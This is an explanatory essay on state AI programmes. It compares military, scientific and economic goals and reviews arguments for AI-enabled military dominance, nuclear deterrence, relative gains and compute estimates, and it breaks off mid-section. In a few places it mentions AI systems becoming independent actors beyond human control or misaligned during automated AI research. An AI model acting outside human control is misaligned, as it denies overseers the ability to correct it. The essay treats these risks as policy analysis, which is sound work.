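# Military dominance or other goals: how the purpose of a state AI programme changes its plan for success

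## What is a state AI programme, and what goals can it have?

A state AI programme is an organised effort in which a government funds, directs or owns the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), alone or with companies. The government may want armed forces that no rival can beat, faster scientific discovery or a richer economy, and the officials who ask for the money often promise all of these. A programme can pursue several aims together until chips, staff or secrets run short. The aim that then takes priority is its primary goal. This goal shapes the plan for success, which is the series of steps by which the people in charge expect to reach the goal, including what they will count as finished.

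A few technical terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than human experts at all cognitive work. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Computing power, or "compute", means both the specialised chips that train and run models and the amount of calculation they perform. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces stronger ones.

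In late 2026, the strongest models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also begun to speed up AI research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report of dramatic acceleration at Anthropic and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

In American official documents, "Super Intelligence" can now refer to quite ordinary software. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but the order keeps the old legal definition of AI for the time being, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains.

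### Four forms of programme

In the loosest form of state AI programme, a company designs, trains and owns the model, and the government pays to use it, much as it pays for aircraft. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Such a large customer has a good deal of power over its suppliers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), compares AI companies with arms makers and points out that the US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing, yet controls them more tightly than it controls most firms. It is their main buyer, issues the security clearances, places its own staff in their facilities, and can make them put government orders first under the Defense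 Production Act.

In a partnership the government also contributes things that companies lack, such as public data or national laboratories. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is one such partnership. The order directs the Department of Energy and its laboratories to build a digital platform that gathers the nation's scientific data, with help from companies and universities, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives reasons to expect partnerships in the United States rather than a state takeover. A takeover would be expensive, face legal challenges, and go against American ideology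 and practice. The state also lacks the capacity to run such a project, and companies are most likely to cooperate willingly if they can profit.

A government may instead run all the work as a single project under its control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats this as the most extreme form of government control, and warns that doing it carelessly could harm national security more than leaving development to the private sector. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the creation of an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom wrote in mid-2025 that no national government was publicly known to run its own frontier AGI effort.

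The fourth form is an international laboratory, which several governments sponsor and oversee together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes one for "bridge powers" that want a say in how the world governs AI, and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, proposes including the United States and giving it 52% of the votes. The member states would oversee the project and hire one or more private companies to do the development, so this plan also involves a public-private partnership.

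Many programmes are much more modest than any plan for AGI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes governments in many countries that are building cloud computing, datasets and models as public infrastructure. These efforts attract less attention than the contest between the United States and China, but they also need someone to decide whose work comes first.

### Where the question comes from

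*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), catalogues about 400 research questions under four scenarios for the coming years. In one scenario, the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to take control of AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher write that government involvement might stop short of that, and they mention in one sentence that the softer versions might differ in whether they aim primarily at military dominance, in their overall plan for success, and in their leadership.

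Barnett and Scher also note that a programme's purpose and structure can change over time. A partnership might begin by aiming to keep an American lead, then turn into full nationalisation once the government wants a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The MIRI team opposes any racing project. In its summary of the agenda, MIRI calls pursuing one "unacceptably dangerous", because nobody yet knows how to control systems far more capable than people, and a race leaves little time to notice mistakes. The team wants governments to first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them. Frontier development would stay halted until researchers had good reason to be confident that it was safe to resume, which might take decades.

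Much of this objection doesn't depend on the programme having a military goal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under a national project, and equally high if private companies carry on under light regulation. A government that raced to superintelligence to cure diseases would face the same objection. They rate the risk of war as high under the national project but medium under the private path. These ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and the scenarios differ in government control as well as in aim, so the ratings don't show how much of the extra risk of war comes from the aim.

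### Military, scientific and economic goals

The military goals of a state AI programme can range from advantage to dominance. Military advantage means being better armed or better informed than a rival in some respect, though the rival can still mount a challenge. An army whose AI analyses satellite pictures in minutes has an advantage over an army whose analysts need days, until the second army buys or steals similar software. Military dominance is superiority that no rival can match or effectively resist, and that lasts despite rivals' attempts to catch up. The extreme form of dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological, military or economic lead large enough to impose terms on every other state. Barnett and Scher define it as a position that would let one actor achieve world domination.

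A state that could defeat every rival's conventional forces might still be unable to dictate to a country that can strike back with nuclear missiles. Barnett and Scher count this among the ways a national project could fail.

Experts disagree about whether AI can take a state that far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published opinion into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work and greatly speed up science and growth, but not to give any state a weapon that can defeat all others. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. The camps overlap, and many experts hedge between them. An official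 who accepts the dominance doctrine will find it hard to put anything ahead of the military goal, while one who accepts the replacement doctrine has more reason to begin with laboratories and firms.

A programme with a scientific goal aims to discover medicines, materials, proofs or methods that other researchers can check and use. A programme with an economic goal aims to increase productivity, revenue or jobs, and these aims can conflict. Software that lets an insurer handle the same claims with half the staff raises productivity but may cut employment. A national AI company can earn a great deal abroad while firms at home hardly use its models. The founders of an economic programme therefore also have to choose among these aims. In practice, officials often combine scientific and economic goals. The Associated Press, for example, described the Genesis Mission both as a way to turn government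 data into scientific discoveries and as part of Trump's push to make AI the engine of the economy.

State AI programmes can have other aims too. Bostrom lists a dozen that different designs emphasise, including democratic oversight, safety and a fair sharing of benefits, and concludes that no structure can fully achieve them all.

### How to tell which goal comes first

It is hard to tell a state's goals from its AI systems alone, because AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, is useful in most parts of the economy and in war. Bostrom notes that a model not designed for combat could still plan supply lines, fly drones, speed up weapons research and run cyber operations. A shipping company would pay for the same planning skill, and a drug company for the same research skill. Even economic growth has military effects, because a country that becomes much richer than its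 neighbours can usually arm itself better.

Official statements are not much more informative. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (announcement quoted in Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Leading the world might mean having the best weapons, the most discoveries or the largest exports. The force's membership is also mixed. The director of national intelligence is in charge, and the three vice chairs come from the trade commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon.

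Priorities are better evidence, and five questions bring them out:

1. Who gets the strongest model first?
2. What may the researchers publish?
3. Who can order a halt?
4. Where does the computing power go?
5. What counts as finished?

A single piece of evidence about a state AI programme's goal can mislead. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the federal government access to certain new models up to 30 days before wider release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the National Security Agency, an intelligence body, among the agencies that must carry out the order, along with the Treasury and the national standards institute. A government would ask for those 30 days whether it wanted to attack foreign networks or to repair its banks' software before criminals could use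 the model.

Forethought's plan for an international project gives a fuller set of answers. The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but decisions to deploy a model or release its weights would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for them. The project would continue past AGI to superintelligence, and if necessary an expert committee would decide when it had reached AGI. Many of these provisions are meant to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence, so a programme's primary goal may also be something other than the usual three. The note's author expects many of the details to be wrong.

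To see the differences, suppose a programme has just trained a model that beats all earlier ones at finding software flaws, designing proteins and doing office work. The programme has also opened one new data centre, and its nearest rival is six months behind.

If the main goal is military dominance, the armed forces and intelligence agencies get the model as soon as it works, and the public gets a weaker version later or none at all. Researchers publish nothing that would help the rival, so they keep the training methods secret, and perhaps even the model's existence. Most of the data centre's computing power goes to automated AI research, because a stronger successor would lengthen the lead, and the armed forces use the rest. Pausing for two months of safety tests while the rival keeps working would use up a third of a six-month lead, so the head of government would probably want to make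 that decision personally. It is hard to define when the programme has succeeded, because a superiority that holds today also has to hold against whatever the rival builds next.

If science is the main goal, the protein designs matter most. University and hospital researchers get the model early and publish their results and methods, except for material that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A committee of scientists allocates time in the data centre by the merit of the proposals, and work on the successor model has to wait its turn. The laboratory's director or an outside safety board can stop the work without ruining the plan, because a discovery is still useful if it arrives two months late. A project is finished when other laboratories have repeated its result.

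An economic programme would use the office skills in firms and public agencies, which get the model once it is reliable enough for daily use. Its developers may keep the weights as a trade secret, but they publish instructions, prices and test results because customers need them. The data centre mostly runs the current model for those customers. A regulator or a court can take the product off the market, though this would reduce sales and output. The government would judge success by the measures it chose at the start, whether productivity, revenue or jobs, so a highly capable model that few firms used would count as a failure.

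The model's skill at finding software flaws is the hardest part of the case. Suppose it finds a flaw in an operating system that half the world uses. Officials running an economic programme would tell the manufacturer, because their own customers use the system. Officials who put dominance first have a reason to keep the flaw secret for use against the rival, but they also have a reason to get it fixed, because their own army and banks run the same system and the rival's model may find the flaw in six months.

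## Why might a government put military dominance first?

An official who would keep a software flaw secret to use it against a rival must think superiority is worth some risk to their own country's army and banks, which may have the same flaw. The most ambitious reason to seek superiority is the belief that the first state to build advanced AI will be able to overpower all the others. A government might also care more about its lead over a rival than about its own growth. It might want a lead so that it can keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states, or it might focus on military AI because private investors already pay for civilian AI. Some decision-makers also gain from a military programme whether or not the country does.

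People who make these arguments often slide from "AI will matter greatly in war" to "AI will give lasting dominance". The first claim is easy to support. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold off Russian advances, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), but neither country became impossible to challenge.

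Both claims appear in a list that American officials often use, from the research organisation RAND. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

1. suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to hit back;
2. shift the balance of power more broadly, as armed forces adopt it at scale;
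3. help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
4. act as an independent player that no human controls;
5. make the world less stable while states race to build it.

A state would benefit simply from being first only if AI produced a wonder weapon. For the broader shift in power, Mitre notes that in past military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it.

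### The decisive weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the wonder weapon in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* rests on four premises:

1. Once AI systems automate AI research, they will go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years.
2. Billions of these systems will then work on military technology, and robot factories will build what they design. The state that owns them will pass through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
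3. A lead of that kind defeats any opponent, even one with nuclear weapons.
4. The leading state can hold its lead for long enough to use it.

Believers in dominance also assume, as Amadori and colleagues note, that the state will be able to control the superintelligence it has built.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compresses a century of progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

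By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead equals only five years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight opponents whose equipment is five years newer. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive if AI went from human to superhuman ability in that time, because superhuman hacking might shut down armed forces with older technology before anyone had built a new weapon. This version of the argument assumes much faster progress than the Gulf War comparison does.

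The comparison has other weaknesses. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its weapons, shipped them to the Gulf and trained people to use them, whereas a state with a new superintelligence would at first have mostly designs. Fearon argues that turning a brilliant idea for a drone swarm into a working force takes factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Robot factories might shorten this process, but they too are only a forecast.

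The fourth premise concerns holding the lead, which Aschenbrenner himself warns China could steal. He thinks a spy could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in an hour's call, and that lax security also exposes the model weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) records the objection that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner's answer is for the government to lock down the laboratories. However, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his dated forecasts, found that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response he expected. His forecasts about computing power and energy held up better than those about politics.

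Those who expect a lasting lead can reply that a thief still needs chips, electricity and factories, and that the leader may have a better model before the thief has made much use of the stolen one. This reply is partly right. If a rival steals every new model three months after the leader finishes it, the rival is always three months behind. That gap matters little if AI improves slowly, and could matter a great deal if it improves very fast. But a state with only a three-month lead would have to keep renewing it or use it at once. Such a lead falls short of lasting superiority and would tempt the leader to attack early.

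### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The third premise has drawn the most detailed criticism. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating "second strike". To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the victim's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launched. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

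A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an idea of how good the attack would have to be. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. An attacker breaks even when the value of victory, V, satisfies

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

As an invented example, suppose an attack does the attacker 1 unit of harm, retaliation would do 100, and the enemy has ten submarines at sea. If the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, and the chances are independent, it has a 60% chance of sinking all ten. Victory would have to be worth about 69 units to justify the attack. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of sinking all ten rises to 90% and the required value falls to about 12. Small improvements therefore matter a lot when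 the chance is already high, which is a reason to take Aschenbrenner's claim seriously. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one trick that fools the sensors could save several submarines, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this calculation with a race to AGI, in which the loser ends up with almost nothing and has no second strike, so fear of retaliation deters nobody. But the paper assumes that the winner dominates absolutely, so it can't settle whether nuclear weapons would prevent that domination.

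Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear forces would probably still deter a state with more advanced AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they said that submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. Their owners can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Mobile launchers can move under netting and among decoys. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter that may tell them to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Many of these measures are cheap enough for a state far behind in AI to afford.

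Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to disrupt them, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could put a reliable probability on success. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a desperate state from smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because they were too expensive, not because they were physically impossible. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then afford constellations of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry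 much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would make it easier for a leader to order.

Pimpale's example assumes a larger fall in interceptor costs than he forecasts. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

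Even the tenfold fall in costs looks hard to achieve. Pimpale cites two launch companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, production would still account for 31% to 51% of today's costs, so hardware would become only two or three times cheaper. Production costs would also have to fall by 70% to 80% for the full tenfold fall. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that suppliers' prices also include a lot of office work. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000 though its parts cost a few thousand.

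His case is stronger on speed. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI went from human level to superhuman in months, the defender might not have time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that this could create dangerous periods, especially because rivals might not notice if a state got much better at analysing data it already collects. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

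A government might also accept a strike that destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. On that view, destroying 90% of an arsenal would be worth something. Many academic theorists of deterrence reply that the remaining 10% would still be devastating.

Fearon is wary of arguments that assume a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. He writes that if it could control minds or disarm any enemy, racing to build it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to conceive of.

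On this evidence, deterrence will probably survive if AI improves gradually, but nobody can be confident about what happens if it improves suddenly. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if deterrence holds, and that if deterrence fails, the danger is grave whoever wins. A government that accepts this has good reason to spend money on quieter submarines and better-protected communications, which it can do without making dominance the goal of its AI programme.

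States may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if no such strike is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also warn that using AI to make military decisions could make a major war more likely, which would endanger the leading state as much as its rivals.

### The gap over a rival

The argument from relative gains assumes that a state's security depends on how strong it is compared with its rivals. If so, a government should prefer a small gain for itself alone to a large gain shared with a rival. This argument applies even if AI never produces a decisive weapon.

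Suppose two countries, Home and Rival, each choose between a civilian and a military AI programme. A civilian programme adds 8 points to the national income of the country that runs it and 6 points to the other's, through published research, trade and cheaper products. A military programme adds 5 points for the country that runs it and none for the other. The numbers are made up, and the gap in each cell is Home's gain minus Rival's.

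| | Rival chooses civilian | Rival chooses military |
|---|---|---|
| Home chooses civilian | Home 14, Rival 14 (gap 0) | Home 8, Rival 11 (gap −3) |
| Home chooses military | Home 11, Rival 8 (gap +3) | Home 5, Rival 5 (gap 0) |

A Home government that cares only about growth picks the civilian programme whatever Rival does, because 14 beats 11 and 8 beats 5. One that cares only about the gap picks the military programme either way, because +3 beats 0 and 0 beats −3. The two governments have the same forecasts and reason correctly from them, but they choose differently because they want different things.

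Most governments care about both their own gain and the gap between it and their rival's. Suppose Home values its own gain minus some fraction w of Rival's gain. Switching from a military to a civilian programme gives Home 3 more points and Rival 6 more, so Home prefers to switch only if 3 is greater than 6w, which means w is below one half. If both governments care most about the gap, both choose military programmes. Each then gets 5 points instead of the 14 it would get if both chose civilian programmes, and the gap is zero.

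The right size for w depends on what a rival could do with its extra wealth. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when states can use force against each other at an acceptable cost. Nuclear weapons make that cost very high. According to Winter-Levy, the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still have little power to make it do things it strongly opposes. The relative-gains argument therefore also depends on whether deterrence will last, since a government that expects it to last has less to fear from a rival that grows faster. That government may still worry about territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war over, or about allies without nuclear weapons.

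The table leaves out other countries too. A military programme that withholds its results from Rival also withholds them from Home's allies, whose growth can add to Home's security.

### Keeping dangerous AI from others

A government might want a lead so that it could stop other states from gaining dangerous capabilities. American intelligence describes North Korea's biological weapons programme as limited in its ability to engineer organisms, and Aschenbrenner worries that millions of superintelligent researchers would remove that limit. In another chapter, *The Project*, he argues that the United States must lead the way to a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence and enforce it if necessary. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules.

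He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it still controlled its systems, but it probably wouldn't dare if it were only two months ahead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would meanwhile offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries in return for their support. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that this might bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. They also observe that people with such views seldom confidently predict that the democracies will win.

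The argument depends on three claims: that AI in the wrong hands could do enormous harm, that a strong lead would let a state prevent that harm, and that the state would use its lead to do so. The first claim has wide support. Even Fearon, who thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify a race, believes that weapons of mass destruction in the hands of small groups deserve more attention than they get.

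The second is less secure because it covers two different tasks. Police, export controls and better defences against disease can do much to stop terrorists, and none of them requires superiority over China. Stopping a nuclear-armed state from building its own superintelligence is far harder and, if that state refused to bargain, would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

The history of nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner uses as his precedent, is mixed. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after the two countries had worked out a common draft. By then, each could destroy the other. Fearon sees a similar shared interest today in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from small groups, though he expects monitoring to be much harder because the same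 research has large civilian benefits.

Whether the leader would use its lead for prevention and safety depends on the people in charge. A government that fears losing a two-year lead may never feel able to spare six months of it for safety work, and a coalition with overwhelming power might not keep its promises to countries outside it.

### What private money leaves out

Private investors already fund commercial AI heavily, so a government adds little by building another chatbot. It adds more by funding what markets neglect. Defence is the standard example, because nobody can sell households individual protection from invasion. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, addressed its 2025 memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* to the US president. The memo reports that private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times as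 large in the US as in China, which ranked second. It recommends several state programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI for national security. One, with a general in charge, would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, partly because military sites can get building permits quickly.

A defence label also brings legal powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders first, finance new factories through loans and guaranteed purchases, and demand information from industry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act to make companies report their largest AI training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

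Aschenbrenner argues that the state can also offer protection from spies. He doubts that any private company could withstand China's intelligence services without government vetting, monitoring and guarded data centres. He also thinks it unacceptable for a chief executive to command what would effectively be the country's most powerful weapon. Civilian uses would come later, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

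These arguments give a government good reasons to spend on what companies won't provide, but weaker reasons to put military dominance first. Markets also neglect basic research, vaccines for poor countries and AI safety testing, so the same premise would support a scientific programme. The legal powers in the Defense Production Act don't depend on a military goal either, because the Act defines national defence very broadly. Trump used it to obtain ventilators in 2020, and Biden used it for infant formula in 2022. A government that wanted AI models only for medical research would still have good reason to guard their weights.

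The commercial AI boom weakens the case for a separate military programme in one respect. The armed forces can buy access to companies' models, so a government seeking military advantage has to pay only for adapting and testing them and for training soldiers to use them.

### Who gains from the threat

Officials, contractors and politicians also have their own interests, which can explain why a government chooses a military goal, though they don't justify it. A defence ministry that persuades the legislature that AI is a race gets a larger budget, and its suppliers get contracts. A politician who warns of a foreign threat looks stronger than one who talks about productivity.

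The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how this can happen. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon overtake the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which stood to receive new missiles and bombers in response, tended to give the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellite photographs came in, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration continued its build-up anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

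Self-interest explains only part of the error. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and analysts had little evidence to contradict him until the photographs arrived. But the institutions that gained from a high estimate had no reason to doubt it.

Some of today's advocates have a financial interest too. Aschenbrenner launched a fund to invest in AGI alongside his essays, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage in their account of the race narrative, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An interest doesn't make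 a claim false, and a person who sincerely expects superintelligence might well invest in it. Some companies also have the opposite interest, such as a chipmaker that wants to sell to China and does better if Washington sees AI as ordinary trade.

The missile gap closed because satellite photographs made it possible to count launchers. AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of what a model can do are often imprecise or wrong even when the testers have access to the model. A satellite can photograph a rival's data centre, but the picture won't show how good the model inside is or what the rival means to do with it.

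## What is the plan for success when the goal is dominance?

A programme that aims at dominance succeeds or fails by comparison with its rivals, so it needs information about them. Its plan has six steps. Barnett and Scher base their version on essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and warn that they may have misread some of their sources, which are often vague. They also list seven challenges the programme would have to overcome. The table shows each challenge beside the step where it matters most.

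| Step | What must be true | Challenges on the MIRI list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather talent and computing power | More people and chips bring faster progress | Technical limits: stronger AI needs more chips than the country owns |
| 2. Deny them to rivals | Rivals can't buy, smuggle or do without them | Keeping the lead |
| 3. Secure the work | Thieves and saboteurs stay out | Proliferation to terrorists or hostile states |
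| 4. Automate AI research | AI systems keep finding improvements, and people keep control of the systems | Technical limits again; misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their builders intended |
| 5. Turn the lead into usable military capability | Designs become working forces before the lead runs out | Conversion into a decisive advantage; war |
| 6. Settle the world that follows | Leaders use their power with restraint, and other countries accept the result | Abuse of power |

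War could come well before the fifth step. In one of Barnett and Scher's examples, Russia threatens nuclear war to stop the United States from even attempting a rapid round of automated AI research. They also point out that a project could lose control of its AI because it hurried, even if control turned out to be technically easy. The plan could also fail if nobody dared to use a superintelligence for fear that the people in charge would abuse it.

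### Gathering talent and computing power

Heavy spending doesn't always produce a breakthrough. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 conference paper, Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature, and nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 physicists knew how, and separate teams worked on uranium enrichment, metallurgy and the explosive lenses that set off the bomb. Levin and Maas call the amount of work that people can do in parallel a problem's "surface area". A "runway" begins when the surface area is large enough for a huge budget to finish the job within a few years.

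Governments can misjudge when AGI is close enough for a large, concentrated effort to achieve it. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on a Strategic Computing Initiative with aims close to what people now call AGI, though it had only a primitive idea of what the task involved.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AGI is on the runway:

1. Researchers have split the problem into parts they can solve separately.
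2. They know roughly how much performance a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy.
3. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
4. If one approach fails, there are others to try.
5. Experiments give quick results.
6. Well-informed companies and governments behave as if the goal were within reach.

In 2020 the sixth sign was missing, because no AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year. It is plainly present now, although companies may be spending because they hope for commercial profit rather than because they see a clear route to superintelligence.

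*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how much computation a state could add to AI training. It estimates that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. This figure lies between the results of two calculations. The first is based on NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme, which was 0.8% of American national income, or about $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second uses projected sales of the chipmaker Nvidia to estimate that the United States could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a common AI chip, which would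 allow about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this, especially if the government used the Defense Production Act to put the project first in the queue.

The estimate assumes ample money, firm political support and a steady supply of chips. A war over Taiwan could cut that supply, and sudden demand from the state could raise prices. A thousandfold increase in scale also requires trial runs, which take time however large the budget is. A programme that began in late 2026 would probably miss the 2027 date.

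In this estimate, the Apollo-sized budget adds little to the average of about $230 billion a year that American companies were already on course to spend on hardware. Berg and Ho attribute about one of the two years gained to consolidation alone, because a single project with all the chips would have four to five times as many as the largest company. By contrast, Levin and Maas imagined a state spending 10 to 100 times as much as existing projects. Ten times $230 billion would be about 7.5% of American national income every year.

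Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, unlike in the Manhattan Project. The state would therefore contribute mainly its authority to merge companies' work, and the companies would have a lot to lose. Barnett and Scher list some ways to bring them in: payment, extra chips, help with security, appeals to patriotism and legal compulsion. Compulsion works better on data centres than on researchers, who can resign.

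### Denying a rival what it needs

Berg and Ho's estimate matters for dominance only if larger training runs produce a lead. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave strong reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when he published the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and argued that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the details in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure.

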